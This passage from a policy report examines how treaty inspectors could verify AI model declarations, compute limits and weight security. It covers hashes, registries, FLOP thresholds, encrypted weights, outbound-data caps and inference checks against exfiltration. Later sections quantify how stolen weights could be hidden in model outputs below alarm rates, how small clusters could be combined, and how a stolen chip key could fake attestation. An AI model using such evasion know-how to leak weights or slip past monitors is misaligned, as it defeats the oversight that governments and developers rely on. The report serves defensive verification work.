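Developers could make this slightly harder to exploit by hashing the file in pieces. If a 1-terabyte file is split into a million pieces, each with its own registered hash, changing one weight breaks only one of the million matches. But a simple program can change a weight in every piece. To recognise altered copies, inspectors would need the fingerprints that compare weights for similarity, which require access to the weights or a trusted machine to make the comparison.

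A useful declaration would therefore contain more than hashes:

| Entry | What the party would report | How inspectors could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Hashes, size and number format | To confirm that a model existed on the start date |
| Origin | Dates and site of training, chips used, total FLOP | To compare with chip purchases and electricity bills |
| Lineage | The parent model and the FLOP of each later run | To add up post-training against the 10²³ limit |
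| Checkpoints | Hash and stage of training | To recognise a model that someone trained further from an old checkpoint |
| Compressed versions | Hash, method and original model | To connect a smaller file with its original, whose hash is different |
| Fine-tuned versions | Hash, purpose and changes to guardrails | To identify variants more dangerous than the original |
| Distilled models | The model whose outputs they learned from | To trace a connection that the weights may not show |
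| Holders | Organisations and sites with copies of closed models | To know where to look, and to establish that a false entry was a violation |

Distilled models need their own entry partly because they can be small. A company might distil a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP into one trained with less than 10²⁴, and a list restricted to large training runs would miss the smaller model.

The list could be very long. Suppose a developer has 10 base models, each with 50 checkpoints and 20 fine-tuned versions, and stores each fine-tuned version in three number formats. It would have to declare 1,100 files besides the finished base models. Negotiators might reasonably let developers delete old checkpoints before the treaty starts, although inspectors couldn't confirm that no copies remained.

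Epoch AI's public database is a possible starting point. A copy of it, *All AI Models*, has about 21,000 entries, with fields for the base model, the computing used for fine-tuning, the chip-hours and whether the weights are available, but none for a hash. In its projections, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a post-trained version of V3. Inspectors would have to list the two separately, though counting them together makes sense for studying trends.

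Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking changes made after the treaty starts with cryptographic audit trails, which resemble the version histories that programmers keep. These could show that one model is a slightly modified version of another, which would be useful because developers often change a model after outsiders test it and before releasing it. But a trail that begins with the treaty can't reconstruct a model's earlier history.

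### Existing filing duties in the EU and China

The European Union already collects some of this information. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) says the EU's guidelines apply these duties to models that can generate language and were trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. According to EUbusiness, providers of systemic-risk models, which include those above 10²⁵ FLOP, must notify the EU's AI Office without delay.

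Article 111 of the EU AI Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this deadline. Newer models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce compliance since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

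Some providers have not published a training summary for every model. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* noted that OpenAI had published one for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. If Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI might not need a second summary unless the two differ significantly. Outsiders can't tell whether Sol's summary is missing or unnecessary without knowing whether Sol was built on Luna.

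Lineage also affects the deadline. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that if the original and the modified version were both on the market before 2 August 2025, both have until 2027 to comply, and if both came later, neither gets extra time. A treaty would also have to cover old models that developers modify after it starts. The draft agreement handles these more simply, by applying the 10²³ limit to any further training.

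China's register covers services. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms. China's general rules on algorithms require them to file within ten working days after a service starts. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of the generative AI services that have completed the process.

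Inspectors could use both registers to look for commercial models missing from a treaty declaration. They would be much less likely to find a model that a military or intelligence agency had kept to itself, because the EU's duties also apply only when a provider places a model on the market. Neither register records how many copies of a model exist.

### Evidence from before the treaty

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, nuclear weapons analyst Ankit Panda (2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a state's civilian programme remains civilian, whereas arms control lets states check that the others are keeping to agreed limits. A declaration of models would need both kinds. A government would first find out what models its companies have, and then rival governments would have to decide whether to believe the result. Most company records are more useful for the first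 check than for the second.

Purchase records can show how much training was possible. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors and letting foreign inspectors check samples. The records would miss much of the black market. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably reached China that way. Even complete records would show only how many chips a country had, and the country could have used them for many things.

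Suppose a country had a million H100s for three years before the treaty. At 40% utilisation, the chips could have done about 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If inspectors could account for 90% of that, the rest would be enough for eight training runs the size of the one for xAI's Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To rule out even one hidden run of that size, old records would have to account for about 99% of the computation.

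Training logs are more detailed but easier to falsify. Developers kept them for their own engineers, on machines they controlled, and could have rewritten them at any time before inspectors arrived. A company could also describe a hidden run as a failed experiment. Inspectors would find this hard to disprove, because experiments do fail and developers delete the results.

Inspectors can check the logs against records that a third party holds, such as a cloud company's bills or an electricity supplier's meter readings. The IAEA did something similar in South Africa when it compared enrichment records with electricity use. This works well against a private company, but a government may be able to make its suppliers change their records too.

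Developers could make their logs more credible by giving an outside body a hash of them every month, starting before there is a treaty. They couldn't then rewrite those logs without detection. The hashes wouldn't show that the logs were accurate, but a developer would have to plan any deception from the start.

Interviews and whistleblowers may provide the best evidence, because people remember projects after someone has deleted the files. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Their draft allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers. A researcher's own government may supervise the interview, which protects the researcher from misconduct but may also discourage truthful answers.

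The draft offers whistleblowers asylum, protects their families and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them. Scher and colleagues also mention paying whistleblowers, but warn that governments might see this as bribing citizens to betray their country.

If 200 people know about an omitted model and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%, assuming they decide independently. With 20 people, it is 18%. An old commercial model is therefore hard to conceal, because its developers had no reason to keep it secret when they made it. A model that a government planned to hide from the start may have had a much smaller and more carefully chosen team, and a hidden copy may have only one witness.

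Intelligence services might intercept a message about an undeclared model or recruit somebody who has used it. Members could then request a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the treaty's council calling for one. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Inspectors who did get in would find an undeclared data centre much more easily than a drive with a model on it.

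### Hiding a model in advance and admitting it later

Negotiations would probably give governments months or years of warning, during which a government could secretly train a model, copy it to a few drives and return the chips to ordinary use. The chip register and every later account of computing would then be accurate without revealing the model. An idle model on a drive leaves no trace comparable to the dust that North Korea's undeclared plutonium left in its glove boxes.

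The draft also gives developers a reason to rush large training runs, because a model trained before the treaty takes effect can stay in use whatever its size, while the same run afterward would be illegal. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by choosing an earlier cut-off date, such as the day talks begin, and applying stricter rules to models trained after it. Developers would need to file hashes of their models by that date so that they couldn't later pass off a newer model as an older one.

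Past arms treaties often required countries to get rid of existing weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the warships each country had to scrap. Countries couldn't keep hidden copies of those ships, as they could with AI models. An AI treaty that required governments to delete their old models would give them a strong reason to leave some off the list, and nobody could verify the deletion. Letting governments keep using the models they declare gives them less reason to hide any, which is perhaps the best argument for the draft's approach.

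A government may still want to hide a model that is much better than its rivals realise, or one it built for cyberattacks. It may also omit a model by mistake. Some laboratory directors in the smallpox survey found virus after honestly reporting that they had none, and a large AI company could easily forget an old backup.

An amnesty would let parties correct such mistakes, but the draft doesn't include one for old models. The closest provision requires a member that discovers a training run above the limits to report the run and, if it is still going, halt it. A treaty could give parties a period, say a year, to declare omitted models without penalty. After that, it could punish late declarations less severely than omissions that someone else exposes.

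A government might exploit the amnesty by secretly running a model for the whole year and declaring it on the last day. To discourage this, the amnesty could cover possession but not use, and a party that declared a model late could have to keep it switched off until inspectors had examined its history. These conditions should not be so harsh that an engineer who finds a forgotten backup has a good reason to erase it and tell no one.

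An amnesty is unlikely to persuade a government that hid a model to declare it, since it removes the penalty for confessing but not the advantage of having the model. Its main benefit may be that inspectors can interpret later discoveries with more confidence. No one could tell from the smallpox vials in Maryland alone whether they had been hidden or forgotten. If a country has had a year to search its disks and correct its list without penalty, forgetfulness is a less convincing excuse for a frontier model that turns up afterwards. It is still quite plausible for an extra copy of a model already on the list.

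## Setting detection thresholds and deadlines for models that can be copied

A list of existing models gives inspectors a starting point, but negotiators still have to decide the smallest later violation inspectors must be able to detect, and how soon. For nuclear material, the IAEA defines the amount as a significant quantity, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and the deadline as a timeliness goal, such as one month. Neither measure applies directly to a file that people can copy.

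### One copy is enough

A holder needs only one copy of a model to make more, much as a laboratory needs only a trace of smallpox virus to grow more. A second copy is useful as a backup, but further copies add almost nothing, because the holder can make them in minutes whenever chips are available to run them.

The significant quantity is therefore one copy. This is nearly useless as a target for inspectors, who would have to detect a single illicit copy even though copying leaves no shortfall to measure.

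Chips are still scarce, and a holder needs them to train a new model, modify an old one or run one at a harmful scale. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore limits computing. It caps new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and requires inspectors' approval for those above 10²² FLOP. Further training of an existing model is capped at 10²³ FLOP, and any one group of chips outside monitored sites is capped at 16 H100-equivalents.

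A group of chips exceeds the cap on chips if together they can perform more than about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second or have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work on the same job, or have connections between machines totaling more than 25 gigabits per second.

The 16-chip threshold is a compromise. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily and clusters of 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the numbers further in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* and concedes that inspectors probably couldn't monitor clusters of 16 reliably.

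### How long a violation takes

On 16 H100s, a training run reaches 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Scher and colleagues assume a fast 8-bit number format and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. In a 16-bit format at 40% utilisation, the same runs would take about 18 days and five years.

More chips shorten the run in proportion, if they work together equally well. On the faster assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, so

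days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP ≈ 11,700 ÷ number of H100s

These 11,700 chip-days are the draft's closest equivalent to a significant quantity. A timeliness goal then depends on how many chips a cheater might have.

| H100s working together | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 130 | 22 hours | 9 days | 90 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
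| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

Inspectors who visited a 16-chip site every 90 days would have about eight chances to notice a two-year training run before it finished, but only an 8% chance of arriving during a one-week run to 10²² FLOP. The draft doesn't require visits to sites this small. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless.

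A hidden cluster of 130 chips is more worrying. If a member secretly took 130 H100s from a declared site the day after one of its 90-day updates to the chip register, it could complete a prohibited run before the next update. A count would then reveal the missing chips, but the model would already exist. With monthly counts, the member would need about 390 chips to finish the run in time.

The draft has other rules that could expose the theft sooner. Members must give 14 days' notice before they move any AI chips, and inspectors may watch the transfer. Inspectors also monitor how chips at declared sites are used. That monitoring has to be continuous at a large data centre, because 10,000 chips could pass the limit in little more than a day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable now, but describes them as labour-intensive and unable to provide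 continuous monitoring.

Inspectors also have to find a prohibited training run early enough for governments to stop it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that detecting one after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Daley therefore wants chips that report on their work during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated penalties, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

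Inspectors have far less time to detect the copying of a model. A 1-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The interval between updates of the chip register is nearly 10,000 times as long. An inspector would have to return every few minutes to have a good chance of seeing the transfer.

Periodic inspection can therefore meet the months-long deadline for detecting a prohibited training run on a small cluster, but not the shorter deadlines for detecting a run on thousands of chips or the copying of a model.

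### Combining small clusters and running models for longer

The two-year figure applies only if the cheater uses a single cluster of 16 chips. Fifty such clusters, with 800 chips in total, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days if they worked together as efficiently as a single data centre. The draft forbids this, since it counts chips on the same job as one cluster wherever they are, but it is difficult to notice that 50 small sites are working together.

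*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses the draft's limits to study this problem. It points out that governments can't enforce a limit on connection speeds when they approve a chip sale, because the buyer chooses the network later. In its calculations, sites with enough memory to hold the model typically trained almost as fast as one data centre, unless the connections between them were slow. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends counting a cluster's memory as well as its computing power, as the draft already does.

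If a memory limit isn't enough, Barnett suggests that governments could lower the number of chips allowed outside monitored sites, ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or rely on intelligence agencies. A lower chip limit would make inspections more intrusive, and a competent adversary might disguise the transfers.

Users can divide inference among sites too. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that many small deployments may together match a large one without any of them crossing a detection threshold. Some networks already split a single request among machines in different places.

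A holder can also get more from a model by running it for longer. "Reasoning" models spend extra computation on a problem before they answer, which can improve the result without changing the weights. The draft's FLOP thresholds count only training, so they don't limit this extra computation. Daley gives it as a reason training compute can't permanently replace measuring what AI can do.

The limit on unmonitored chips still slows a holder down. Sixteen chips running all year provide about 140,000 chip-hours, which a data centre with 10,000 chips provides in 14 hours. The limit helps against a government that needs thousands of copies working at once, for example to find weaknesses in many computer systems before their owners fix them. It would help much less if one copy could do the harm in a few weeks.

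### A threshold that drifts

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who observed that the IAEA's quantities for uranium date from its first safeguards glossary, in 1980. Experts dispute whether the agency's quantities are too high, but the physical properties of uranium and plutonium haven't changed.

The same amount of training computation produces a better model each year because developers find better algorithms and prepare better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained with the same amount of computation. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. From results like these, Epoch AI calculates that the training computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five per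 year.

If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years

value of a run in today's FLOP = actual FLOP × gᵗ

Scher and colleagues use a threefold gain in training efficiency per year. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, and after five years it would match one that used 2.4 × 10²⁶. They point out that the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which might not be possible and which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable in any case.

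The factor of three comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on models released between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates of gains in training efficiency are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how fast the computation needed to match an existing level of ability falls. The weighted average is 60× per year and the median is 16×. The paper forecasts 20× for the following year, while Epoch AI's best guess is 10×.

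| Source | Yearly gain (80% interval) | What 10²⁴ FLOP could match after two years | Ban needed after two years to prevent the same abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | 10²⁶ FLOP today | 10²² FLOP |
| MIRI | 20× (2× to 200×) | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, the ban threshold would have to fall within two years to the level at which the draft now begins monitoring. But the published estimates that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1× to 300× per year. The rate is hard to estimate because developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, benchmarks become too easy to be useful for comparing models over long periods, and there is little public data on post-training. Negotiators can be fairly confident that the threshold will drift, but the rate is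 too uncertain for them to agree on a reliable schedule of reductions in advance.

The drift might also slow under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain comes from using a few good methods at ever larger scale. Epoch AI reports that, in one of the paper's comparisons, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM (an older kind of network) at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If gains like these depend on scale, a cap on training would limit them. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so it is uncertain whether they apply to a limit a million times higher.

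Distillation could have the opposite effect. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's abilities while using 3% of the computation, according to Epoch AI. Under the draft, developers could keep using models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and could train a small new model on their answers. The draft restricts large training runs to approved techniques, but this restriction doesn't apply below 10²² FLOP.

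AI systems could also speed up the drift by doing AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether such research could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. It did in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving. Tadepalli's central estimate is about 2.5× per year (range 1.5× to 7.5×), but that estimate mainly measures the computation needed to run models rather than train them.

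A fixed limit on running models would also loosen over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. It attributes a factor of about three per year to better algorithms, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. At that rate, the 16 chips a holder may keep outside monitored sites could do about nine times as much useful work after two years.

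Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods to slow the drift. They would also let the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would last 30 days unless the United States and China approved an extension. This could work for gradual progress, but a single discovery can come with little warning. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

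### Is computation a good measure of danger?

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers can't measure that until they have trained the model. They can calculate the size of a training run before it starts, so they are less likely to exceed a limit on size by accident. Larger runs cost more and generally produce more capable models, and outsiders can check their size by monitoring chips.

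The relationship is loose, though, because a smaller run with good data can produce a better model than a larger run with poor data. Post-training and long inference can also add abilities, and researchers understand these effects less well than those of the initial training. How to count operations is also unsettled, since chips can use different number formats. The draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

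A computing limit also covers harmless work. Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for some medical AI, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, so inspectors would need to judge the purpose of a run as well as its size.

The most serious objection is that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. Researchers have found scaling laws that relate the size of a training run to how well the model predicts text. These laws don't directly predict whether the model can carry out AI research or help someone make a weapon, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI describes the 10²⁴ limit as a gamble that this much computation, with the methods available before the treaty, isn't enough to create superintelligence.

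MIRI proposes a low limit on training compute. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new training runs smaller than the ones that produced models already in use. A run at the limit would cost around $1 million. A low limit is a reasonable response to uncertainty if one accepts MIRI's view of the danger, but a government that expects large benefits from new models could use the same uncertainty to argue for a higher limit.

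The IAEA's significant quantities are cautious too, and Moore stresses that they aren't the minimum needed for a bomb. But physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb takes, and negotiators have no comparable knowledge about AI.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered the United States three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would reassure both sides, but they could also be used to spy. The governments disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

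Daley argues that three and seven reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not a technical finding. Negotiators on AI would likewise have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must detect, how quickly and with what probability. They can calculate that a 90-day interval is long enough for a prohibited run on 130 hidden H100s, but they would still have to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

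Nuclear thresholds involve similar choices. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses a threshold of 4 kg of plutonium and the IAEA uses 8 kg because the two agencies make different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would need to inspect about twice as often. Moore calls the IAEA chronically underfunded, so its members argue about money as well as risk when they consider changing the threshold.

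Opponents of a treaty can exploit real technical doubts. During the test-ban debates, they pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on the geology, the construction work and the other traces it would leave. Daley expects opponents of an AI treaty to treat every imaginable way of evading a computing limit as proof that nobody can verify it. Some of their objections will be sound, and negotiators will need a way to identify them.

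Asking for more monitoring may not settle the dispute. Detailed records of chip use could reveal a company's research schedule or how quickly a country could expand a military project. If a government fears this, it will release less data, which leaves its rivals less certain and gives their domestic critics a reason to demand more access. Daley proposes monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other secrets. Before governments commit to positions, joint tests would establish what these systems detect and what they leak.

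The Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, is a precedent. Its work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, with regular revisions. Even two years of talks would weaken a limit chosen at the start. If training became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would, by the time the treaty took effect, permit models that had needed nine times as much computation when the talks began.

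## Confining weights to known machines

Someone with a fast connection can copy a 1-terabyte model out of a data centre in about 13 minutes, probably before an inspector notices. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make copying much slower or make a copy useless on any other machine.

Scher and Thiergart set two conditions for verifying how a country uses a model. Inspectors must know about every running copy, and the agreed oversight must apply to every known copy. That oversight might be a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. It achieves little unless the first condition holds, because a government could run a filtered copy in one city and a hidden, unfiltered copy in another.

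Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to meet the first condition is to keep the weights in a few monitored places. In 2024 they estimated that the necessary security would take one to five years to develop.

### Encrypted weights and the chips that can read them

If only certain chips can obtain the key to a model's encrypted weights, a stolen copy of the file won't run anywhere else. A typical system works like this:

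1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key, which should never leave the chip, and signs a certificate that identifies the chip.
2. The developer creates a random key for the model, encrypts the weights with it and stores the key on a separate key server.
3. When a chip starts up, it calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with its private key. This step is known as attestation.
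4. The key server checks the signature and looks up the chip and the software on its approved lists. If both are there, it sends the model's key in a form that only this chip can read.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the model.
6. To revoke permission, whoever manages the key server takes the chip or the software off the list.

Confining weights to known machines is a use of confidential computing. An Anthropic paper on the subject identifies three parties to a typical inference job: the model owner, the data owner, and the service provider. A treaty would add inspectors, who would want to know which chips had received the key that decrypts the weights.

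A chip whose access has been revoked can keep using weights it has already decrypted until it restarts or has to renew its authorization, so the key server might require renewal every day. If a key leaks, the developer can re-encrypt the weights with a new one, but anyone who has the old file and the old key can still decrypt the weights.

Encryption also shifts the problem from protecting the weights to protecting the key, which is far easier to copy. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, about one thirty-billionth the size of a 1-terabyte model, and fits on a slip of paper as 64 characters. The system therefore confines the model only if the hardware never reveals the key. If the key stays secret, inspectors can go back to counting chips, which nobody can copy.

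Two governments could share control by splitting the key:

model key = part A ⊕ part B

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the two parts bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If each government holds one randomly chosen part, neither can work out the key alone or approve a new chip without the other. An approved chip has to combine the parts internally, because anyone who saw the whole key could keep it.

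The weak point is then the chip that does the decryption, which Scher and Thiergart doubt is secure enough. They also warn that someone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location. In this system, a thief could use the stolen key to make an ordinary computer look like an approved chip, and the key server would send it the model's key.

Baker and colleagues note that some of these security features are already common in AI chips because they help with ordinary cybersecurity. For a treaty, though, governments might have to replace chips that turned out to be insecure, and they might not trust the supplier. China, for example, would have to trust attestations from chips designed by an American company.

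Scher and Thiergart also suggest a more speculative way to make copies useless. A monitored data centre would perform a small but essential part of the model's calculations, such as one layer of the network, and other sites would do the rest. Nobody could run the model without the monitored centre detecting it. This works only if the missing part is very hard to reproduce.

### Limiting what can leave

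A second approach is to seal the data centre and cap its outgoing traffic. The time needed to send a model out is

days = size in bits ÷ (bits per second × 86,400)

At 1 megabit per second, a 1-terabyte model takes 93 days to send, or about three months. Compressing the weights would shorten this.

The cap also limits the data centre's legitimate work. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, about four characters each on average. For a rough estimate of a large site's output, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second. If the answers leave as plain text, a cap allows the following:

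| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte | Chips that could send all their answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 156,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1,600 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 16 |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | Less than one |

A cap is therefore practical for a small site that answers a few important questions. It is much less useful for a commercial service, because 200,000 chips at full capacity would send out a terabyte of ordinary text about every ten minutes.

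Anthropic adopted an early version of this approach when it released Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes the measures, which the company announced on 22 May 2025. They included "preliminary" limits on data leaving the systems that hold the model's weights, so that security staff could detect and block an unusually large transfer. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would have great difficulty getting the weights out before being noticed.

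The limits were among more than 100 security controls. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, for example, and employees' computers could run only approved programs. Anthropic aimed the controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for comparing such defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was a co-author. They also defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

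| Level | Attackers it could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Most of those agencies' top-priority operations |

Anthropic's 2025 measures seem closest in aim to SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, however, Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, though she expected this to become less common. The think tank IAPS warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that the AI data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

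*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5, the top level, into detailed requirements. It draws on US government standards for rooms that hold classified information and for equipment that might leak radio signals. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 building that only runs trained models. The system would have strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data through in only one direction. Its designers would also use mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

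RAND says operators could build such a site today with proven technology, but it recommends starting with detailed design and prototyping. Because the site would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

Even a perfectly sealed building protects only the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of it. A government that learned the methods could train a similar model without the original weights, if it had enough chips.

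### Checking the answers

A data centre that serves customers has to send answers out, and someone who controlled the servers might hide pieces of the weights in those answers. A third mechanism, inference verification, checks whether the declared model produced the declared answers.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The server then adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a short starting number, called a seed. A verifier with the same model, request and seed can therefore calculate which token the server should have picked:

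total = score + temperature × random number

discrepancy = highest total − total of the token the server sent

The temperature setting controls how much the random numbers matter. If the server sent the expected token, the discrepancy is zero. If the highest total is 7.31, a rounding difference between two chips could explain a token with a total of 7.30, but an honest server would hardly ever send one with a total of 4.10.

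Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The check takes less computing time than generating the original answer because the verifier can process all the tokens in a finished answer at once.

The method can also detect a substituted model. Operators sometimes save money by running a cruder version of a model that stores each weight in 4 bits. Given 300 tokens from an honest server and 300 from one running the cruder version, the test ranked the second server as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. Inspectors could use this to catch an operator that registered one model and ran another. Some smaller changes, such as a slightly higher sampling temperature, were harder to detect when the honest servers used different types of chip.

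In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to limit theft. For one model with 30 billion weights, they calculated that hidden data could take up less than 0.5% of the answers' theoretical capacity without setting off an alarm, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. At that limit, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

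A thief can hide more data in the output of a busier service. Cankaya and colleagues applied the same leak rate, about 0.1 bits per token, to 200,000 chips at full capacity. At that scale, the hidden data could reach 40 megabits per second, enough to send 1 terabyte in under three days.

Checking answers works much better with a cap on outgoing data. If a site may send only 1 megabit per second and hidden data can use 0.5% of that, leaking a terabyte takes about 50 years.

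### Weak evidence from many answers

If inspectors checked every token from those 200,000 chips, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token would produce 40,000 false alarms a second. Rinberg and colleagues left each operator to decide how to combine the results from many tokens.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a running score that starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

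new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how much each answer counts. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 2. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. If 10% of answers are suspicious, as expected from an honest server, the average multiplier is 1, so the score does not tend to rise. If half the answers are suspicious, the score typically reaches 200 after about 13 answers.

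The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch. Its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. Monthly plutonium balances don't have this guarantee. But the monitor's guarantee holds only while the model, the equipment and the mix of requests stay the same as when the inspectors calibrated it.

In tests on four models, the monitor caught a simple attack in all 1,000 simulated runs, typically after 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' method would class as dangerous. That rule missed the simple attack and falsely flagged the honest server in every run.

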